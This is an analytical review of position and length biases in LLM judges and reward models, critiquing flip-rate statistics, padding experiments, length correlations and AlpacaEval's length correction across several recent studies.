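When the order of two answers is swapped, a judge that has to choose between them can pick the same answer both times, the first slot both times, or the second slot both times. Picking the same slot twice is a flip, because a different answer wins each time.

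A judge can flip without having any position bias. Suppose that order has no effect on it, but its verdicts are noisy, so that it picks answer X with probability p each time. It flips if it picks X once and the other answer once:

flip rate = p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

With p = 0.9 the flip rate is 18%, and with p = 0.5 it reaches its maximum of 50%. A mixture of easy and hard pairs can't exceed 50% either. Now suppose instead that a judge ignores the answers and picks the first slot with probability q. It flips whenever it picks the same slot twice:

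flip rate = q² + (1 − q)²

If a judge ignores order and independently picks the same answer with probability q each time, its two verdicts agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². This is never below 50%, and with q = 0.9 it is 82%. A flip rate above 50% in a two-way choice is therefore evidence that order matters. If the judge can also declare ties, and changes to or from a tie count as flips, noise alone can produce a flip rate of up to two thirds. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports a rate above even that limit for Llama 3 8B, which gave inconsistent verdicts on 76.2% of 1,120 pairs.

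Awuni and colleagues applied the 50% limit to their panel, where the overall flip rate was 55.4%. The individual rates were 78.8% (Gemma), 53.4% (Yi), 47.3% (Llama) and 42.1% (Qwen). Only Gemma is far above the limit, and without it the average is 47.6%. The researchers conclude that the flip rates of Llama and Qwen are consistent with either noise or a mild position bias.

Their data contain another number that can. A judge that picks the same answer in both orders picks each slot once, so only flips can move the share of first-slot verdicts away from 50%:

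first-slot share − 50% = (pairs with first slot twice − pairs with second slot twice) / 2

The panel chose the first answer 77.8% of the time, so pairs on which a judge picked the first slot in both orders must outnumber pairs on which it picked the second slot in both orders by about 56 percentage points. Flips make up only 55.4% of all pairs, so nearly all of them must have favoured the first slot, whereas noise would have split them evenly. The Llama and Qwen judges, too, were therefore mostly choosing by position when they flipped.

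This also suggests that the judges paid some attention to the content of the answers. If Yi had picked slots without regard to content, it would have picked the second slot twice on about 14% of pairs, given its flip rate. It almost never did, which fits a judge that follows content on some pairs and defaults to the first slot on the rest.

When a judge's probabilities are available, showing it the answers in both orders is enough to separate its preference for an answer from its preference for a slot. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) models the log-odds of choosing answer X as 2θ + 2β when X comes first and 2θ − 2β when it comes second, where θ is the preference for X and β is the preference for the first slot. Suppose a judge gives X an 80% chance when X is first and 60% when it is second. The log-odds are 1.39 and 0.41, so β is a quarter of the difference, about 0.25. Without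 the slot preference, the judge would give X about 71%. With only one order, a strong preference for X would look the same as a strong preference for its slot.

### Asking the same question again

The 50% limit is a crude test, because most judges are much less noisy than a coin toss. A better baseline is how often a judge changes its verdict when it gets the same prompt twice. If order has no effect, swapping the answers should change the verdict no more often than repeating the prompt does.

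In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times on identical prompts at temperature 0, the setting that is supposed to remove randomness from a model's output. The chance that two runs gave different verdicts ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, depending partly on the benchmark. For Gemini 2.5 Pro it was about 5%. The changes were concentrated in close calls. On comparisons where Gemini's verdict changed at all, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time.

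A small pilot in the same paper also swapped the order of answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash and the weaker Flash-Lite. The paper says this ruled out position bias for that pair, because the verdicts were about equally repeatable in both orders and the same model won overall. But a judge can give the same verdict every time it sees one order and still pick a different answer when the order is swapped. The same model winning overall in both orders shows only that any position bias was too small to outweigh the difference in quality. Ayyagari cautions that the result may not hold for closely matched models.

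In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) repeated each of 29 comparisons 50 times at temperature 1, which allows random variation, and found that 13.6% of verdicts went against the judge's own majority. At temperature 0 the figure fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. The paper calls this minority share (1 − p) a flip rate, but the chance that two runs disagree is 2p(1 − p), which could be as high as 23.5% when the minority share is 13.6%. The trials also randomised the order of the answers, so some of the variation may come from position.

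Yagubyan also reports that GPT-4o-mini prefers the first answer, based on "answer A" winning the majority on 21 of 29 questions. But GPT-4o-mini had written every answer A, and Yagubyan concedes that self-preference could explain part of the result.

### Twenty-one judges on easier and harder pairs

In a June 2026 study, Norman and colleagues measured position bias in 21 judges from nine providers and repeatability in 17 of them. All the judges ran at temperature 0, with built-in reasoning switched off or kept to a minimum where possible. The researchers measured position bias on 2,391 MT-Bench comparisons as how far the share of verdicts for the first answer was from 50%. For repeatability, they repeated each prompt three to five times and measured flip rates on MT-Bench and on JudgeBench, a set of 350 harder pairs in which one answer is objectively correct.

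| Judge | Position bias (points) | Repeat reliability, MT-Bench | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 19.2 | 0.992 | 18.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.5 | 0.988 | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.3 | 0.932 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.7 | 0.959 | 12.7% | 38.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8 | 0.977 | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 2.0 | 0.888 | 18.1% | 15.6% |
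| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.4 | 0.958 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.4 | 0.917 | 9.5% | 12.1% |

Repeat reliability is agreement between runs beyond chance, with a maximum of 1. Across all 21 judges, position bias ranged from 0.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. The researchers write that frontier models have lower position bias, but there are clear exceptions, such as GPT-5.4, which had more position bias than GPT-4o (4.5 points), a model almost two years older.

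Qwen 3 8B is the best example of a judge that is repeatable but not impartial. Its individual runs matched its own majority verdict 99.5% of the time, so noise can't explain why swapping the answers changed its choice on 18.9% of MT-Bench pairs. High repeatability is compatible with strong bias, since a judge that always picked the first answer shown would repeat itself perfectly, though Norman and colleagues call the combination a paradox.

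The published bias sizes are less trustworthy than the flip rates. In a two-way choice, position bias can't exceed half the flip rate, because it is half the difference between the two kinds of flips. Qwen 3 8B's published bias is 19.2 points, but its flip rate allows at most 9.5. The figures for nine of the 17 judges exceed this limit. Ties may be the reason, since MT-Bench allows them. If ties count in the total but not as wins, an impartial judge that declares a tie 20% of the time will choose the first answer 40% of the time and appear to have a bias of 10 points. The two measures also come from separate runs, but judges this repeatable shouldn't differ so much between runs.

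Flip rates depend heavily on which pairs are judged. The average rose from 9.9% on MT-Bench to 17.3% on JudgeBench, and GPT-4o-mini's rate tripled. But the rates for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell, probably because the JudgeBench pairs weren't close calls for them. They picked the correct answer about 96% of the time, compared with 68% for GPT-4o-mini.

This agrees with the broadest study of the question, *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025), which collected more than 150,000 verdicts from 15 judges on 22 tasks. (A 2026 study of padded and truncated answers has the same main title.) The 2025 study found that position bias varied considerably between judges and tasks and was too systematic to be chance. The bias depended strongly on the gap in quality between the two answers and only weakly on the length of the prompt's parts.

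Flips are also partly predictable from a single order. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) used simple classifiers on the internal activations of four judges, recorded as each judge compared a pair of answers in one order. The classifiers predicted whether swapping the answers would change the judge's choice, and they did so better than predictors without access to the activations. So some pairs are more prone to flips than others, but this doesn't separate noise from slot preference, since both are more likely to change the choice when the two answers are nearly tied.

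Each JudgeBench pair has one correct answer, so a judge that flips its verdict when the order is swapped is right once and wrong once. GPT-4o-mini's 38% flip rate would account for 19 points of its roughly 32% error rate, assuming that it declared few ties. Judging each pair in both orders identifies the flipped pairs but not which verdict is correct.

### Averages that cancel

Kimi K2.5 has a position bias of only 0.4 points but flips its verdict on 9.5% of MT-Bench pairs when the answers are swapped. MiniMax M2.7 has a bias of 2 points and flips on 18.1%. Position bias is an average, so flips towards the first slot cancel out flips towards the second. A judge that picks whichever answer comes first on 10% of pairs and whichever comes second on another 10% has a bias of zero and a flip rate of 20%.

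Noise would produce this pattern and probably explains some of MiniMax's flips, since MiniMax was the least repeatable of the 17 judges. But a judge that reliably prefers the first slot for some questions and the second for others can also produce it.

*JEV versus LLMs* (2026) had a model compare pairs of statements in both orders, in replications of two political science studies. The model's choice flipped on 8.8% of pairs in the first study and 8.5% in the second. It leaned towards the second statement by 3.6 points in the first study, but its average lean in the second study was only 0.3 points. When the researchers repeated 493 identical requests, the winner changed just 1.4% of the time. So most flips in the second study must be real order effects that cancelled out in the average, unless its comparisons were much noisier than the repeated ones.

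Order effects that cancel out on average can still change which answer wins. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) studied the order of items within a scoring rubric, not the order of the answers. GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest average bias of the judges tested, but reordering the rubric items still changed its top-ranked answer for 21 to 38% of prompts.

### The slot next to the article

Zarei and colleagues' November 2026 study shows that the layout of the prompt can determine whether a judge favours the first or second summary. Four open models each summarised 200 Guardian science articles to about a tenth of their length. Four judges then compared all six pairs of summaries for each article, in both orders and with no ties allowed. One layout put the article before the two summaries, and the other put it after them.

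The table shows how often each judge picked the same slot in both orders. The last column gives the share of verdicts that changed when the researchers repeated identical prompts. They did this for 50 of the articles, using only the layout with the summaries first.

| Judge | Layout | First slot twice | Second slot twice | All flips | Changed on identical repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Article first | 52.3% | 1.0% | 53.2% | – |
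| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Summaries first | 7.2% | 25.5% | 32.7% | 4.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Article first | 10.7% | 17.3% | 28.0% | – |
| GPT-4o-mini | Summaries first | 10.2% | 35.8% | 45.9% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | Article first | 15.4% | 11.7% | 27.1% | – |
| GPT-5-mini | Summaries first | 8.4% | 40.2% | 48.6% | 12.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Article first | 19.3% | 5.9% | 25.2% | – |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Summaries first | 11.3% | 12.3% | 23.7% | 14.9% |

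Most of these flip rates are below 50%, so the noise limit alone would not reveal an order effect, but repeating identical prompts does. GPT-4o-mini almost never changed its verdict when a prompt was repeated, but changed it on 45.9% of pairs after a swap. For GPT-OSS-120B, noise accounts for well over half of the flips in the layout with the summaries first. The remaining flips divide almost evenly between the two slots, so they may be order effects that cancel out.

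In seven of the eight rows, the judge favoured the slot next to the article, which is the first slot when the article comes first and the second when it comes last. DeepSeek-V3.1 reversed its preference completely when the article moved. A general preference for the first answer can't explain the results with the summaries first. Three judges favoured the first slot when the article came first, which a preference for the most recent text can't explain.

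The pattern is less regular than "seven of eight" suggests. In the layout with the summaries first, GPT-OSS-120B's preference was only 148 pairs to 136, which could easily be chance. GPT-4o-mini favoured the second slot in both layouts. The study covers only four judges and one kind of task, so adjacency to the source text may not predict the preferred slot for other judges or in other tasks, and many comparisons of chatbot answers have no source text.

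Zarei and colleagues interpret position as a fallback that judges use when they can't detect a difference in quality. The flipped pairs were hardly more alike than the consistent ones (0.876 against 0.868 on a measure of text similarity), which seems to count against this interpretation. But all the pairs were very similar, which leaves little room for a contrast, and text similarity is a poor measure of whether two summaries are equally good, since they can share almost every word while one gets a crucial number wrong. The fallback explanation agrees with Shi and colleagues' finding about quality gaps, but the summary study has no independent measure of quality to test it.

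### Letting the judge declare a tie

If judges choose by position because they have to pick a winner, a tie option should reduce the bias. In seven of eight settings in the summary study, adding "Equal" to the plain prompt reduced the number of pairs on which the judge picked the same slot in both orders. But judges often declared a tie in one order and a winner in the other. When these cases are also counted as inconsistent, inconsistency rose in six of the eight settings. For GPT-5-mini with the article first, it rose from 27.1% to 39.2%.

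Allowing a judge to declare a tie can change its verdicts even when it almost never declares one. With the article first, DeepSeek-V3.1 declared a tie on only one of 1,200 pairs, but its flip rate rose from 53.2% to 69.8% when ties were allowed.

The researchers then combined the tie option with what they call reflection. The judge first writes a separate analysis of each summary, covering consistency with the article, informativeness, coherence and fluency, without naming a winner. It then compares the summaries on each criterion, using the same two analyses in both orders. The combination reduced inconsistency by 44 to 65% in all eight settings, compared with judging each criterion without reflection or ties.

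That baseline is easy to beat, because forcing a winner on every criterion usually made the judges less consistent than asking for one overall verdict. Compared with the plain forced choice, the combination reduced inconsistency in seven settings, for example from 53.2% to 18.1% for DeepSeek-V3.1 with the article first. But for GPT-4o-mini in the same layout, inconsistency rose from 28.0% to 36.0%. This comparison is rougher, because one figure covers verdicts on four criteria and the other covers a single overall preference.

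Much of the improvement comes from ties. With both changes, the judges declared a tie in both orders on 51 to 67% of comparisons and chose the same winner in both on only 9 to 29%. When GPT-4o-mini named a winner in both orders, the two winners differed 42 to 51% of the time, about as often as expected by chance. The ties may be correct, but the study has no human judgments to check them against.

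Treating flipped pairs as ties after the fact discards real preferences along with the position effect. When Awuni and colleagues looked only at pairs on which a judge was consistent, the family lift rose from 6.7 to 21.1 points. This increase shows that many flips in a panel can hide other biases, but the higher number isn't a corrected estimate, since the more stable Qwen judge contributes many more of these pairs than Gemma does.

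### Whether judges prefer the first answer

Zheng and colleagues wrote in 2023 that most judges favour the first position, which was true of the three they tested. The claim also fits the four open judges in Awuni and colleagues' panel. When swapping the answers changed these judges' verdicts, they had nearly always picked whichever answer came first.

By contrast, most of the eight judges tested in *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising in chatbot answers, leaned towards the second version. Llama 4 Maverick leaned towards the first, and GPT-5.4 showed no clear preference. Norman and colleagues' results for 21 judges don't show which position the judges favoured, because their measure records only the distance from 50%, not its direction.

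Counting how many judges favour each position wouldn't settle the question either, because a judge's preference can reverse when the prompt changes. In the summary study, with the summaries first and a forced choice, GPT-4o-mini chose the first summary in 37.2% of its verdicts. When the researchers added a tie option to the prompt, that share rose to 59.5% on the same summaries, although the judge declared a tie in only 0.5% of its verdicts.

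The claim that judges prefer the first answer therefore doesn't hold in general. Order does affect the verdicts of most of the judges tested, especially on pairs that are hard for them to tell apart. The effect can be small. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed fewer than 4% of their choices after a swap on either of Norman and colleagues' benchmarks, and some of those changes would have occurred if the same prompt had been repeated without a swap.

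## Length and LLM judges: three tests that give different answers

Zarei and colleagues used summaries of about the same length in their position test because they had already found that judges usually picked the longer one. Researchers have recently tested for length bias in three ways. They equalise the lengths of answers, pad or cut an answer to see whether the verdict changes, or correlate length with verdicts across thousands of existing answers. The results range from a strong preference for longer answers to no preference, sometimes for the same judge.

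### Making the summaries equally long

Zarei and colleagues found that the first summaries their four models drafted often missed the target length, a tenth of the article. When judges compared these drafts, the longer summary won 74% of decided pairs. A program then counted the words and sent each draft back for rewriting until it was within 10% of the target. After that, the longer summary won 57% of the time, and the rate varied little between judges, from 54.7% to 59.1%.

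The 17-point drop may not be due to length bias, because the rewriting also changed the content. Most of the first drafts were too short. The median draft by GLM-4.5-Air had only 23% of the target length, and this model was in three of the six pairings, so about half of the comparisons typically set a fragment against a much fuller summary. The rewriting prompt then specified how many words the model could add "to include more important details". A judge that assessed only content would have preferred the fuller summary at first and lost that preference once the fragment had been filled in. The researchers acknowledge that their procedure controls length but doesn't guarantee that the meaning stays the same.

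The remaining 57% is also hard to blame on length, because the winning summaries were on average only about one word longer than the losing ones, compared with 13 to 14 words in the first drafts. That average is a little misleading, since pairs in which the shorter summary won count against it. The typical difference within a pair can be estimated from the published correlations between length and verdict (0.25 before rewriting and 0.16 after):

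spread of length differences ≈ (winner's average extra words) / correlation

This gives about 54 words for the first drafts and 6 for the rewritten summaries. If the effect of length on the log-odds of winning were proportional to the number of extra words, a ninefold smaller difference would reduce the longer summary's win rate from 74% to about 53%. The actual rate was 57%, so something else seems to be involved, unless most of the effect comes from the first few extra words. Six words are enough for one more fact, and the better summariser may also tend to use slightly more of its word limit. Comparing several summaries by the same model would remove the second explanation.

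### Padding an answer

Editing an answer gives more control over its content. *Judging the Judges* used Gemini 2.5 Flash to expand 50 short answers from an average of 64 words to 178, adding elaboration but no new facts. It also cut 25 long answers to about 40% of their length, which removed real content. The preference scores below are the share of verdicts favoring the longer text minus the share favoring the shorter one, so 0 means no preference.

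| Judge | Preference for longer text, plain prompt | Preference for longer text, rubric and both orders | Chose the complete answer over the cut one, plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.56 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.36 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.28 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.14 | 100% |

The study concludes from its results with the plain prompt that Claude prefers concise answers, but the evidence is weak. Claude's score of −0.12 means the shorter text won six more pairs than the longer one, which could easily be chance unless nearly all the other pairs were ties. Flash's +0.24 is a margin of 12 pairs, which could also be chance. Only the results for Llama and Gemini Pro are clear.

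Position could also have affected the plain-prompt scores. The longer text came first in 34 of the 50 pairs, and the judges saw each pair in only one order, so a judge that always picked the first answer would have scored +0.36. The third column is better evidence on this point because the judges saw each pair in both orders and the study counted contradictory verdicts as ties. A judge that always picked the first answer would therefore have scored zero. All five judges, including Claude, favoured the longer text under this protocol.

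The prompt also differed, though, asking for step-by-step reasoning and for scores on five criteria, including completeness and reasoning depth. Longer answers may do better on those two even when the extra text adds little. Asking for reasoning without the criteria also moved Claude to +0.06 and GPT-4o to +0.26. So the claim that Claude penalises padding is based on one prompt, and the effect isn't statistically reliable even with that prompt.

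The padding may also have added information. It is difficult to nearly triple an answer's length with "detail and elaboration" without doing so, and no human readers checked these pairs. In 16 of the 50 pairs, the version meant to be longer was shorter than the original. The study scored whichever text was longer, but in those pairs that was the original answer, so choosing it doesn't show a preference for padding.

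An earlier version of the analysis confused the longer answer with the answer in a particular slot. The published paper corrects the scores, but one of its summary claims is still that judges prefer concise answers "across all models". The corrected scores show the opposite for three of the five judges.

The results on the truncated pairs rule out a general preference for brevity, but a judge that always picked the longer text would have done just as well.

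Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, added the same generic text to answers from LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs designed to mislead judges, so that they wouldn't accidentally introduce new facts. The verbosity score was 0.547 for the small Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for four much stronger MiniMax models. They conclude that stronger judges are less biased but still have some bias.

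It is unclear what the score of 0.547 measures. If it is the share of verdicts that changed after padding, Qwen3-1.7B was extremely sensitive to the padding string. Random variation can't explain that many changes, because the judge's repeated votes were so strongly correlated that two of them would disagree on fewer than 3% of pairs. But if the researchers padded the worse answer and counted how often the judge chose it, the padding added only one percentage point. The judge's accuracy on the original pairs was 46.3%, so it already chose the worse answer 53.7% of the time. A control with unpadded answers would show how much the string itself contributed.

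### A correlation close to zero

For each of their 21 judges, Norman and colleagues calculated the correlation between the verdict and the difference in length between two unedited answers, using 2,391 MT-Bench comparisons. The highest correlation was 0.0103, for GPT-4o-mini. They conclude that length bias has fallen substantially since 2023 and recommend that people who validate judges with standard pairwise prompts stop prioritizing it. They caution that they tested only one prompt.

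Their panel includes all five judges from the padding table. Llama 3.3 70B, which favoured the longer text most strongly in that table, has a correlation of 0.0011. Both results could be right, since a judge may prefer padded versions of short answers without scoring longer answers higher across a whole benchmark. But the null result has several problems.

One is that even an unbiased judge should usually show some correlation. If longer answers on MT-Bench tend to be better, a judge that recognises quality will tend to choose them. Excluding ties, the better judges in the panel agreed with the human verdicts about 85% of the time. Suppose that their disagreements have nothing to do with length. Then:

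judge's correlation ≈ (2 × 0.85 − 1) × human correlation = 0.7 × human correlation

A judge's correlation of 0.003 would imply a human correlation of about 0.004. So either length was almost unrelated to human preference on this benchmark, or the judges favoured short answers more than people did, just enough to cancel the relationship. Norman and colleagues don't report the human correlation, although they had the human labels.

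A coding error could also produce these numbers. The researchers showed each pair in both orders, but they don't say whether they reversed the sign of the length difference after the swap. Suppose answer X has 300 words, answer Y has 100, and the judge picks X both times. The length difference, first answer minus second, should be +200 when X comes first and -200 when Y comes first. If the software kept it at +200 in both cases while recording which position won, one verdict would count for length and the other against it. Even a judge that always picked the longer answer would then have a correlation of zero.

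The published values are suspiciously small. With this many comparisons, chance would scatter the correlations by about 0.015 to 0.02 around zero, so only about a quarter of them should fall within 0.005 of zero, but 18 of the 21 in the table do. The judges evaluated the same pairs and often agreed, so the 21 values are far from independent and don't prove an error. A simple check would be to run the same software on an artificial judge that always chooses the longer answer. If the length differences roughly follow a bell curve, the correlation should be about 0.8.

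Norman and colleagues contrast their correlations with reports from 2023 that length and style explained 20 to 40% of the variance in verdicts. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance, so 20 to 40% corresponds to correlations of about 0.45 to 0.63. The gap is very large on either scale, but the earlier figures came from different answers and methods, and the oldest judge in the new panel dates from April 2024. Running GPT-3.5 or the original GPT-4 on the same comparisons would show whether the judges had changed or only the measurement.

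Other studies with recent judges find that longer answers get better verdicts. In the medical panel, Ansari and colleagues compared the ranks each judge gave to answers to the same question, adjusting for which model wrote each answer and where it appeared. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places higher out of eight (95% CI 1.20 to 1.43). For simulated conversations with six turns, the figure was 3.00 places. These judges include models newer than any in Norman and colleagues' study, so the near-zero correlation doesn't hold for recent judges in general. But a longer medical answer may cover more of what a doctor needs to know, and the adjustment doesn't account for that.

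*MeditronFO* (2026) shows how much such correlations depend on the answers being compared. When two judges compared a pair of medical models on 516 questions, their preferences correlated with relative length at 0.13 and 0.14, more than ten times Norman and colleagues' highest value. For another model in the study, which wrote longer answers than its rival on 99% of questions, the correlation was −0.14. Some of its answers were cut off at the token limit, and a judge that marks down unfinished answers would appear biased against length in that comparison.

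The best data for a correlation test would be pairs in which length and quality are unrelated. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), the longer output was also the better one in 99.3% of the original pairs, so a correlation there could not distinguish a bias toward length from a preference for quality. In *JudgeBench* (2024), correct answers average 562 tokens and incorrect ones 561, because the same model wrote both answers in each pair. Norman and colleagues used JudgeBench to measure accuracy and consistency, but they ran their length analysis only on MT-Bench.

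### What AlpacaEval's correction assumes

The regression that Dubois and colleagues use to correct AlpacaEval's win rates for length has three terms:

P(chatbot beats baseline) = sigmoid(θ + φ × tanh(Δ / σ) + ψ × γ)

Here θ is the chatbot's general advantage over the baseline model, and Δ is how much longer its answer is. Dividing Δ by σ, the standard deviation of the length differences, puts them on a common scale, and the tanh function makes the effect of length level off when the difference is large. The last term adjusts for the difficulty of the instruction (γ) and how much that difficulty matters for this chatbot (ψ). The corrected win rate is the average prediction without the length term.

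Suppose a chatbot has no general advantage (θ = 0), its length coefficient φ is 1, and the instruction is of neutral difficulty. When its answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, tanh(1) is 0.76 and the predicted chance of winning is sigmoid(0.76), or 68%. Without the length term, the chance is 50%, so the correction attributes all 18 percentage points to length.

That is right only if the length of an answer is unrelated to its quality once the other terms are included. The regression estimates φ separately for each chatbot, from whether it wins more often on the instructions where its answers are longer. If a chatbot writes more when it knows more about a subject, the correction removes part of a real advantage. The correction also assumes that extra length has the same effect on every instruction, although another paragraph probably improves a travel plan more than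 it improves an answer to a request for a single date.

Dubois and colleagues demonstrated the risk with an attack. They cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The uncorrected win rate was 3.7%. But because the short answers lost and the answers of similar length won, the regression predicted a win rate of 25.9% at equal length. The researchers therefore added a penalty on large values of φ, which reduced the prediction to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected rate.

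As its designers intended, the correction makes win rates less sensitive to prompts that ask for shorter or longer answers. When they told the baseline model to be concise or to give as much detail as possible, its uncorrected win rate against its own standard answers ranged from 22.9 to 64.3%. With the correction, it ranged from 41.9 to 51.6%. This makes the leaderboard harder to game, but it doesn't show that the judge was wrong to prefer the detailed answers, since asking for more detail changes what an answer contains as well as its length. The correction also moved the June 2023 version of GPT-4 up 20 places.

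### Length or information

*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu and colleagues) offers a different account, in which judges like longer answers mostly because they contain more information. It splits an answer's quality into two parts:

quality ∝ desirability + information mass

Desirability covers properties that don't depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and freedom from toxic language. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, measured by conditional entropy, or roughly how unpredictable the text is given the instruction.

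To test this, the researchers had GPT-4 judge altered versions of its own answers against the originals. Repeating an answer three times made it much longer without adding information, and the repeated versions lost more often than they won. Long answers filled with broad, unrelated details also lost. Answers written to be comprehensive beat the originals, while concise answers lost to them. A prompt that asked for detail, relevance and logic together raised GPT-4's win rate on AlpacaEval from 50% to 70%.

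These results count against the idea that this judge simply rewards word count. As in the repetitive-list test from 2023, GPT-4 generally didn't favor obvious repetition. But repeating an answer three times in a row is such a plain defect that the penalty for it could hide a mild preference for length. Padding that reads well is a harder test, and Llama and Gemini Pro preferred answers with that kind of padding in *Judging the Judges*.

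The theory is also difficult to refute, because it defines desirability as the probability that the judge will accept the answer, so low desirability can explain any long answer's loss. Entropy is an imperfect measure of useful information, since an irrelevant anecdote can be as unpredictable as a relevant fact. Entropy also rose with word count in GPT-4's ordinary answers, so we can't tell from the detailed answers whether the judge was rewarding entropy or word count.

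Hu and colleagues' practical proposal, AdapAlpaca, compares each answer with a reference answer of similar length instead of using a regression to predict the result at equal length. It doesn't depend on the theory. When they used it to re-evaluate models trained on preference data, the training still improved win rates, but by less than on AlpacaEval, so some of the original gain depended on the models' answers being longer than the reference. As with the equalised summaries, matching length doesn't show whether the lost advantage came from padding or additional content.

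### Whether judges favour length more than people do

*PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of answers in several languages, found that LLM judges favoured longer answers slightly less than people did, so they had no excess length bias relative to people. When two answers differed by 40 to 100 words, the judges chose the longer one about 60% of the time.

*DeepRepoQA* (2026), a study of questions about computer code, makes this comparison for each answer by subtracting the human score from the LLM judges' score and correlating the difference with length. The correlation is 0.179 (p = 0.006), so the judges' scores tended to rise somewhat relative to human scores as answers got longer, but length explains only about 3% of the variation in the gap. The judges scored answers of 100 to 300 words closest to the human scores and were stricter than people on both shorter and longer ones, so the gap doesn't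 increase steadily with length.

In the most worrying result, GPT-4 as judge systematically preferred long answers, even when the long one was wrong and the short one right. The 2024 study by Chiang and Lee, as described in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026), used questions that needed no calculation because the prompt already contained the answer. Since the answers could be checked, the preference clearly made the verdicts worse, whatever people might have chosen. But the long answers consisted of step-by-step calculations, so the judge may have favored visible reasoning rather than length.

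The evidence supports the claim that some judges, under some prompts, prefer an expanded answer to a shorter one that is supposed to contain the same facts. This is a narrower claim than the usual warning about length. The clearest cases are Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, tested on 50 pairs of answers whose content nobody checked independently. The size of the preference changes with the prompt, and the 74% win rate for longer summaries can't be used to estimate it. Norman and colleagues' near-zero correlations don't show that the preference has disappeared, because their method may have been unable to detect it.

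## Length and reward models: a bias that changed sign

A judge that prefers long answers distorts an evaluation, whereas a reward model with the same preference changes the chatbot that developers train with it. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) documented this early on. According to Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, that paper found that length strongly influenced the results of training, often more than features unrelated to length did.

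A mild preference in the data is enough to cause this. Suppose people choose the longer of two answers 60% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model that has learned nothing else will score the longer answer ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405 points higher. Training then raises the chatbot's reward while penalising it for moving away from its original behaviour. The best trade-off between the two is:

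new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(reward / β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1 and the chatbot originally wrote the short and long versions equally often, its odds of writing the long version become e^4.05, or about 58 to 1. It now writes the long version 98% of the time, although people preferred it only 60% of the time.

### The same solution at almost three times the length

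Developers have since curated their preference data to remove this effect. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested how five reward models respond to length. One is an older OpenAssistant model built on DeBERTa, a small language model. The other four are newer and rank near the top of RewardBench2, a reward model benchmark. Three are from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series and one is from the research institute AllenAI.

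The researchers had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct make 100 attempts at each question in GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. For each question they kept one correct solution (171 words on average) and one incorrect solution (184 words). They then had the same model rewrite the correct solution more verbosely, which brought it to 477 words. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one. The last column shows the difference after the researchers applied a correction to the reward models.

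| Reward model | Concise correct solution wins | Verbose correct solution wins | Difference (points) | Difference after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 | +0.8 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 | −5.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 | −3.0 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 | −3.1 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 | −6.4 |

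DeBERTa could not distinguish correct from incorrect solutions when they were of similar length, so its 83.7% reflects a preference for the verbose version rather than skill at maths. The newer models have the opposite bias, against verbose solutions. AllenAI's model preferred the wrong solution 19% of the time when the correct one was concise and 44% of the time when it was verbose.

Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to the curated training data. That is plausible, since AllenAI-Llama-8B and Skywork-Llama-8B use the same base model but differ greatly in how much they penalise verbosity. But the evidence for a change over time is weak, because it comes from only one older model and four newer ones. The older model also differs from the others in size and architecture, and three of the newer models share a training method.

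### What else the rewriting changed

The verbose solutions differ from the concise ones in more than length. The researchers prompted a small model to add explanation and context, and such a model may make a mistake when it adds 300 words to a solution. They checked the original solutions for correctness but do not report checking the rewrites.

Mistakes alone probably don't explain AllenAI's result. If a spoiled rewrite beats the incorrect solution half the time, about 80% of the rewrites would have to be spoiled to lower the win rate from 81.2% to 56.2%. Even if spoiled rewrites always lost, 31% would have to be spoiled. Skywork-Llama-8B scored the same rewrites and dropped by only 7.5 points, so something in them must affect AllenAI's model much more than Skywork's. The smaller drops for the three Skywork models are harder to interpret, because spoiling 10 to 16% of the rewrites would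 be enough to explain them if spoiled rewrites always lost.

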